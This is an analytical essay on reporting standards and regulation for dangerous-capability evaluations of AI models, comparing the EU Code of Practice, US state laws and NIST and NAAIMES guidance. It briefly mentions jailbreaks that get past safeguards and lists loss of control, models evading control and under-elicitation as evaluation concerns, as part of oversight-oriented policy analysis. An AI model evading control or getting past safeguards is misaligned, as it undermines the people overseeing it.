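> This test covers only the last step of an attack in which a criminal with little training locks a hospital's records for ransom. The model starts with administrator rights on a simulated network and has to encrypt the records. We wrote 30 tasks, and two security specialists who had not written them confirmed that all were solvable. We drew ten at random for the final score and spent four working days adjusting our prompts and harness on the other 20. We tested the version that the developer released a week later, but without its safety filters. The model had a command line, one attempt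 at each task and up to 10 million tokens per attempt. It refused none of the tasks and completed 0 of 10. The exact one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 26%, assuming that the attempts were independent. Two attempts reached the token limit while the model was still making progress. We read the logs of all ten attempts and found no technical faults. Five professional security testers, with four hours for each task, completed a median of seven. Before the test, we told the national AI institute that we would count an upper bound below 50% as evidence that the model can't reliably complete this step. We therefore conclude that it can't under these conditions. Two successes would have prevented that conclusion, and a larger budget or a better harness might also change it. The developer paid for this work and gave us access for two weeks. It read this entry before publication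 but had no right to change it. We have withheld the tasks because they could help an attacker, but the institute has read them and the logs and confirms that our description is accurate.

The 26% is the highest success rate at which a model would still fail ten times in a row at least 5% of the time. If the model's chance of success on each attempt is *p*, its chance of failing all ten is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.26. The bound is one-sided because the question is only how capable the model might be. The upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval would be 31%, so an evaluator has to say which kind it used.

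The calculation holds even if the ten tasks aren't equally hard. Failing all ten is less likely when difficulty varies than when the tasks are equally hard with the same average success rate, so the true bound on that average is, if anything, below 26%. The result extends to other tasks of this kind only if the evaluator chose the ten at random from a larger set, as the company did.

Whether the failures are independent matters much more. If the model misread the required output format, it would fail every task for the same reason, and ten failures would be little more evidence than one, after which the upper bound on its success rate is 95%. This is why the entry includes a statement that someone read the records and found no technical faults. The bound also applies only to the model with these prompts, tools and token limit, so it does not account for under-elicitation.

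The full entry lets readers reach their own conclusions. A regulator that requires safeguards at a success rate of 20% can see that the test doesn't establish whether the model reaches that threshold, because a model with that success rate would fail all ten tasks about 11% of the time. A sceptic can ask the company to continue the two attempts that ran out of tokens. Neither could have done this with only the original sentence. The full entry takes about 300 words, most of which describe things the company had to decide anyway.

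### What the institutes agreed in San Diego

Members of NAAIMES met in San Diego in 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. According to UK AISI, they agreed that evaluators should set a clear objective before designing an evaluation and state it in the report. They also wanted the report to describe each evaluation separately, with its own account of elicitation, estimates of uncertainty, and explicit reasons for any claim about the real world. They thought evaluators should check the quality of their results even when money is short, for example by reading the test records.

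The members wanted non-specialists to understand the main findings. Current reports often fail at this. The ten experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed thought that evaluators used these reports more than policymakers did, partly because policymakers lack the time and technical background. *Evaluation Cards* addresses this by showing the same record in two ways. Researchers see that the temperature is missing, while other readers see a plain-language summary saying that nobody documented how the model was prompted.

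Participants couldn't agree on how flexible report templates should be, because evaluations vary so much. For example, STREAM's question about the grading model doesn't apply to the human uplift trial with 153 novices, which needed questions about how the researchers assigned people to groups and what counted as producing a virus. McCaslin and colleagues warn that STREAM's criteria aren't sufficient for uplift studies or red teaming.

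Participants also left open whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how the thing measured could lead to harm. STREAM requires the equivalent, a threat model, but covers only dangerous capabilities. A team that measures translation quality has no attacker to describe. A template could remove at least this disagreement by requiring a threat model for dangerous-capability evaluations and making it optional for the rest.

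Canada's innovation department, ISED, later published *What information should AI evaluators share?* as part of a series by network members. The paper recommends a short compulsory core: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limitations with a measure of uncertainty, and any conflict of interest. It would let evaluators disclose more about systems that could do more harm. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation, and wants templates to remain flexible.

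A short core with extra sections for each kind of test is probably the best answer to the question from San Diego. It would let a reader compare the purpose and limitations of a benchmark and an uplift study, even though their methods have little in common. Some evaluators already voluntarily use a shared standard as a starting point. SecureBio, for example, describes its principles for testing models as an expansion of AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

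### Details that could help an attacker

A full account of a biological weapons evaluation could be dangerous. The questions might reveal which steps are difficult, the model answers might explain how to do them, and a description of successful jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) would show readers how to use them. The participants in San Diego didn't settle what evaluators should share.

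STREAM lets a developer leave out sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and says so in the report. The independent party then publishes a statement about what it saw. ISED similarly distinguishes between the public, the developer, and trusted bodies such as governments. The developer may need to know exactly how the evaluator got past its safeguards to repair them.

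The value of this depends on what the statement says. "A government institute reviewed our methods" could refer to an afternoon's meeting. The statement should identify the withheld material and say what the institute checked, for instance that the questions match the threat model and that the elicitation followed good practice. It should also disclose who chose the reviewer and whether the developer could block an unfavourable statement. Without that information, readers who don't trust the developer might have to rely on a reviewer the developer chose.

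The exemption also covers commercial secrets, which is harder to justify. Developers may have good reason to hide a prompting technique from competitors, but a company could also claim secrecy to hide an embarrassingly small token budget. Requiring developers to show the details to an outsider limits this abuse, as long as the outsider is willing to say when a detail isn't a commercial secret.

Much of the useful information isn't sensitive. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a test had 33 questions, that three experts checked the answers or that the safety team had two weeks to consider the results. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold tasks and attack methods, but it doesn't explain why so many reports omit error bars.

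### Filling in the form

People can fill in a reporting form as thoughtlessly as they can run a prescribed test. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking concrete questions, such as "Did anyone independently review the answer key?", which requires a yes or a no, whereas an evaluator could answer "How did you develop the test?" with a paragraph of generalities. Even a thoughtless answer to a concrete question is informative. If an evaluator writes "one attempt, no practice tasks, default prompt", readers learn that the elicitation was weak.

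Medicine has used this approach for much longer. CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, first appeared in 1996, and McCaslin and colleagues cite it as a precedent. Under CONSORT, a trial report should explain, for example, how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and how they chose the number of patients. Many medical journals endorse the checklist, which can mean anything from mentioning it in their instructions to requiring a completed copy.

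Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials in a review for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research. Journals that endorsed CONSORT appeared to have more complete reporting on 25 of the 27 outcomes compared, though the difference was statistically significant for only five.

The largest effect was on allocation concealment, which means the person enrolling a patient can't find out in advance which treatment the patient will get. Without it, a doctor might steer healthier patients towards the new drug. Of the trials in endorsing journals, 45% described their allocation concealment adequately, compared with 22% in other journals. For sample size and the method of random assignment, trials in endorsing journals were about 60% more likely to give an adequate description.

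CONSORT may not have caused the difference. Journals chose whether to endorse it, and those that did may already have had stricter editors. Fewer than one evaluation in ten adjusted for such factors. But we would expect this pattern if a voluntary checklist helped somewhat and many people ignored it. Even in the endorsing journals, more than half the trial reports did not describe a basic protection against bias.

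AI developers may comply with reporting standards less than medical researchers do. A journal can refuse to publish an incomplete paper, but developers publish their own model reports and may rush to finish them before a product launch. However, the most important reports come from a few companies, so an institute could check every one against STREAM, whereas nobody could check thousands of medical trials.

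Smaller evaluators are short of time. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that thorough reporting takes time that could have gone into the test. McCaslin and colleagues found that they could answer many of their criteria in a few sentences, and they provide a three-page fill-in-the-blank template. Reporting takes the least work if the evaluator keeps notes during the test, because reconstructing the prompts and token limits a month later is slow and leads to mistakes.

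### Weak tests and missing tests

A report can meet every criterion in STREAM and still describe a bad evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. An evaluator could disclose that it gave the model one attempt, a poor prompt and a tiny budget. An expert reading that disclosure would not be misled, but would still not learn what the model could do in a better test.

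Disclosure is still often the first step towards a better test. SecureBio's results for o3 are more informative than OpenAI's because SecureBio ran a harder version of the test. Readers could understand why the results differed because OpenAI had named the version it used. But running the harder version took expertise, money and access to the models. Publishing the weaknesses of a dangerous-capability evaluation achieves little if nobody can repeat it before the model is released.

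Selective reporting is more serious, because even a careful reader may not detect it. STREAM applies to the tests that appear in the report. Suppose a developer writes five sets of ten hospital tasks, and its model has a 50% chance of success on each task. The model has about a 5% chance of solving two tasks or fewer on any one set, and about a 25% chance of doing so on at least one of the five. The developer could then report that set completely and accurately without mentioning the others.

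Medical researchers can do the same with the outcomes of a trial. They are supposed to register in advance what they will measure, and CONSORT requires them to report all of it and explain any changes. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 trials from five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT. In 58, the published outcomes differed enough from the planned ones that the COMPare team wrote to the journal asking for a correction. On average, each trial report also included about five new outcomes that weren't identified as additions.

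Registration still helped, because Goldacre and colleagues could find the discrepancies only by comparing the papers with the earlier plans. Developers could give an institute a list of planned tests before they start. On registration, STREAM covers only whether evaluators registered their interpretation of the results in advance, and those who report that they did not can still earn the full point. The list would have to include any earlier attempts to measure the same capability, because a developer could otherwise run informal trials first and register only the tests whose results it expected to like.

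A list of redline capabilities would make omissions easier to see, because every report would need an entry for each capability, even if the entry was only "we did not test this". A developer could still choose a flattering test. The institute that held the register would have to compare it with the finished report before the model's release. The five medical journals evidently did not make this kind of check, or did not make it well enough, in most of the 67 trials.

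## What current laws and official guidance fix, and what they leave open

Regulators can insist on a full report more forcefully than medical journals can. The European Union and California already have laws that cover evaluations of advanced AI models, New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois requires independent audits from 2028. NIST and NAAIMES have also written voluntary guidance. None of these specifies a test that every model must take, but most fix some other part of an evaluation.

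### The EU's Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a way to meet this duty but does not specify a protocol. The independent experts who spent nine months drafting its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

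According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer can sign the Code or show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Even following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

The Code fixes which dangers a developer must assess. It lists four "specified systemic risks":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
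- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

Only some of the leading companies' own frameworks covered manipulation, so here the Code asks for more than the usual practice.

Signatories must also look for risks that aren't on the list. They start from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They also take account of past incidents and near misses, and their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. This partly answers the complaint that evaluators look only for listed dangers, but the Code doesn't reserve any share of testing time for open-ended testing, so a company could keep it short.

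Under the Code, each company sets its own thresholds, which must describe measurable capabilities. At least one threshold must be higher than the model has reached. The company adds a safety margin for problems such as under-elicitation, and it may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Two companies could therefore both follow the Code and still place the same model on opposite sides of a threshold.

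Appendix 3 requires evaluation results to have internal and external validity and to be reproducible, three of the four aims that Paskov and colleagues proposed. Elicitation must at least match what the attackers in the developer's threat model could achieve. If the threat is a criminal with a few thousand pounds to spend, the hospital evaluation needs a similar budget and the tools he could download. Evaluators also need relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years' experience, and enough computing power to repeat runs. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

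Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless the company searches for qualified ones and can't find any. The Code also exempts a model from this requirement if it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model that counts as safe. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must have no other reason to think it more dangerous.

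But a quick benchmark with a small token budget can fail to show a new model's lead, and the exemption would then remove the requirement for outside evaluators, who might have run a longer test.

### What "state of the art" requires

The Code requires methods that are at least "state of the art" and does not name required tests. It mentions question sets, red teaming and human uplift studies only as examples. Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best at the time.

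A requirement of this kind can become stricter without anyone amending it. Suppose a company tested its model's cyber skills in mid-2025 with a limit of 10 million tokens, which may well have been state of the art then. After UK AISI's March 2026 results with larger token budgets, that limit would be hard to defend for a new model. The company might also have to revise its report on the earlier model, because a major improvement in testing methods can be grounds for an update.

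The drawback is that a company can't be sure in advance that its testing is good enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the Code's elicitation duty with the practices eight developers had reported. These included flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in some tests related to weapons of mass destruction, counting a task as passed if any of five attempts succeeded.

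It is hard to say whether five attempts at a test are enough. A model with a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and a 92% chance in fifty. But fifty attempts could take months if a human expert has to grade each answer. A regulator would have to know the test in detail before rejecting five as too few.

Companies also influence the standard they have to meet. If every developer used a small budget, that would become accepted practice, and a regulator would need other research to show that the state of the art was more advanced. Government institutes provide some of this research, but developers know most about eliciting their own models' capabilities and may not publish their best methods. The Code does require a company to record why it chose its methods and to show that record on request to the AI Office, the part of the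 Commission that enforces these rules.

The chairs of the drafting groups asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to publish guidance in between. Two years between reviews would be too long for a list of tasks but may be adequate for a text that describes what makes an evaluation good. The Act lets companies rely on the Code until a harmonised European standard replaces it, and the European standards bodies are already behind schedule on other parts of the Act.

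### What goes into a Model Report

The Code is much more specific about reporting than about testing. By the time it releases a model, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report, which includes:

- a description of the model and how it differs from the company's other models
- the reasons for judging its risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any human scores for comparison
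- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the access and other resources that internal and external evaluators had
- any available reports from external evaluators, or the reason there were none
- how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months

Published reports have often lacked this information, especially sample questions and the conditions that would make a result obsolete. Random samples are particularly useful because a company that picks its own examples can pick reassuring ones.

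The duty to include all relevant results also makes selective reporting riskier, but the AI Office would still have to find out about any unreported tests.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Companies have to publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A full Model Report could therefore meet most of STREAM's criteria while the public version met very few. Because outsiders can't check the full reports, the AI Office needs enough skilled staff to do so, especially since companies must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. The drafting chairs wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

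### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The maximum is whichever figure is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

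The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. A second set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data, though Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives the figure of more than 30 for the requests as a whole. These reports don't establish that the Commission questioned 30 companies about dangerous capabilities.

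ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports a November update from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. The AI Office was analysing the companies' answers about how they used external experts to test their models, and had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. Both companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said a formal investigation could follow.

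All this shows that the Commission is using its powers, but not whether any company's evaluations met the Code. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in late November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results.

The Commission is building secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. To test a model, the AI Office will have to choose tasks, a token budget and a way of judging the result. Companies would then have good reason to prepare for those choices, so a fixed protocol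 could emerge in practice even though the Code avoids one.

### How much access evaluators need

External evaluators can do good work only if the developer gives them enough access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Code for calling for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. The criticism is slightly too strong, because the Code mentions 20 working days and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. But the Code leaves room to decide that less is appropriate, and its definition of "appropriate" covers best practice, the state of the art and anything more innovative.

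Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to the model, information about it and time to test it. They propose three levels:

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | The model's answers, with minimal information about how it works | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word, with substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
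| AL3 | Full access to the model's internals, including the ability to train it further, with comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

They believe the levels correspond to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. This is their own reading of the Code, and the Commission could decide differently.

Differences in what evaluators can see matter when a model rarely succeeds at a dangerous task. If a model gives a dangerous short answer 1% of the time, an evaluator who sees only its answers may need hundreds of attempts to see it once, while one who sees the probabilities might find it in a single run. The advantage is smaller for a long cyberattack, where the model makes hundreds of decisions in sequence. Time matters more in those tests, and evaluators often get days rather than weeks. UK AISI and Apollo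 Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access to their models. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. A dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards for a real attack, and an evaluator who works for several companies might carry knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with restricted interfaces, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. They point to similar precautions in other industries, but acknowledge that some newer tools for protecting secrets need to become more efficient.

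A reasonable compromise would give the deepest access to a few well-protected organisations. A government institute can guard an unrestricted biology model more easily than dozens of small testing firms can. But this would leave only a small number of evaluators to check developers' claims, and they might all miss the same problems.

Evaluators also need the freedom to publish. Signatories to the Code must give some independent evaluators free access to released models, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days. The Code leaves existing confidentiality agreements in place for tests before release, so a contract like METR's with OpenAI could still limit what the public learns.

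More guidance may follow. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is a workshop report on evaluators' qualifications and independence, and the Commission's *Call for participants* is a request for expert advice on "embedded evaluations".

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

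California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This is narrower than the EU's list. A cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help may fall outside California's definition, while the EU's Code covers such help. California's list also omits mass manipulation.

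The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but according to Stelling and colleagues, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Suppose one company promises fifty attempts at each hospital task and another promises "appropriate cyber testing". If both stop at ten attempts, only the first has clearly broken its promise. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

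Many frameworks were already vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 companies' frameworks between 8% and 34% overall, and most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. A company that adopted the strongest commitment from any competitor on every criterion would score 54%, so more precise promises are possible. Publishing the frameworks puts some pressure on companies to be more precise, because customers and researchers can compare their promises.

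New York's RAISE Act will impose similar disclosure duties on large developers, who will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York lets developers choose their own tests. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits of developers' work.

### What NIST and NAAIMES were ready to write down

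NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmarks, comes much closer than these laws to describing how to run a test. It is a draft for voluntary use, and NIST accepted comments on it until 31 March 2026. NAAIMES still referred readers to the initial draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since.

The draft takes evaluators through three stages, starting with choosing an objective and a suitable benchmark. In comments to NIST, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy is not enough and asked the agency to make reliability a separate objective. In the hospital evaluation, a criminal with only one chance on a live network cares more about the model's first-attempt score than about its best score in ten attempts.

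NIST specifies the actual test only in its new testbed. Participation is voluntary, and NIST warned against reading too much into early results because the first version has few tasks, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

NAAIMES wrote its July 2026 guide for third-party evaluators, including newcomers, who want to run automated tests that already exist. The guide is advice with no legal force. It covers the choice of a test, elicitation, the code, the run and common faults, down to how to label different versions. It leaves out:

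- agent evaluations
- red teaming and tests of safeguards
- judgements by human experts
- tests of how a model tends to behave
- human uplift studies
- how to build a new evaluation
- how to interpret the results

Rules for the excluded methods may still be possible. NAAIMES points readers to METR's example protocol for agents and RAND's suggestions for uplift studies, and it chose automated tests partly because new evaluators are likely to start with them. Still, the first method its members jointly wrote guidance for is the cheapest one, and the guidance excludes the methods that are most informative about real attacks.

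The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an institute could follow it carefully, get a reliable score of 60% on the hospital tasks and still have no official help in deciding whether 60% is dangerous. The EU's Code leaves that decision to the developer. Governments have found it easier to agree on how to measure a capability than on what level of it is unacceptable.

The EU's Code covers all the methods that NAAIMES leaves out, but it describes the qualities of a good evaluation instead of the steps for running one. Official instructions are therefore most detailed for the tests that are furthest from real harm. This could distort evaluators' choices. NAAIMES warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to measure skills that a machine can easily score instead of the one they set out to measure.

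### What an auditor can check

When no law prescribes a test, the simplest standard an auditor can compare a company's work with is the company's own framework. If the company promised in its framework to make fifty attempts at each hospital task and its records show ten, it has broken its promise. The auditor can also check the records for tests that the company left out of its published report.

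Both checks depend on good records. NAAIMES recommends keeping complete logs, including the exact settings and version of the test, and calls it best practice to write down the planned experiments before receiving the model. An auditor could ask for these records whichever test the company used.

Neither check would catch a company that promised a weak test, ran it properly and reported it honestly. To catch that, the auditor has to judge whether the test was good enough. Financial auditors can judge a company's accounts against accounting standards. An AI auditor could use the EU's "state of the art" requirement, which leaves the difficult judgement to the auditor, or the more detailed guidance from NIST and NAAIMES, which is mainly about automated tests.

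Audits will probably create some pressure for fixed protocols. An auditor who approves a model that later causes harm will want to show they followed a recognised procedure, and companies will want different auditors to reach the same conclusion. SB 53 also requires companies to describe how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards. A company that has promised to follow NIST's guidance could be fined for ignoring it, even though the guidance is voluntary.

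The pressure will probably fall first on things that are easy to count, such as days of testing and attempts per task. Minimum figures for these could improve careless evaluations if someone kept them up to date. It would be worse if auditors rewarded companies for running more automated benchmarks, because written guidance exists for those, and gave little credit for a difficult uplift study that they didn't know how to judge.

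A law could require audits of AI evaluations without fixing a protocol. Auditors already certify companies' quality management under ISO 9001, which doesn't prescribe tests for their products. Similarly, AI auditors could be required to give a reasoned opinion on whether the elicitation was adequate. But they would need to be able to run the evaluation themselves, and if few people have that skill, most audits will do little more than check paperwork.

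### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Parts it fixes | What it leaves open | Who it binds, and the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Vocabulary, capabilities covered, report; general quality of the protocol | Tasks, grading, thresholds | Companies that sign it; under the AI Act, fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Capabilities covered, some contents of the report | Protocol, grading, thresholds | Large developers; up to $1 million per violation |
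| New York RAISE Act | Some public disclosures | Protocol, grading, thresholds | Large developers from 1 January 2027; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | None; it adds an independent audit | The choice of test | Developers; audits from 2028 |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Suggested protocol and grading for automated benchmarks | Capabilities covered, thresholds | Nobody; no penalty |
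| NAAIMES guide | Vocabulary; suggested protocol and grading for automated tests | Capabilities covered, thresholds, all other methods | Nobody; no penalty |
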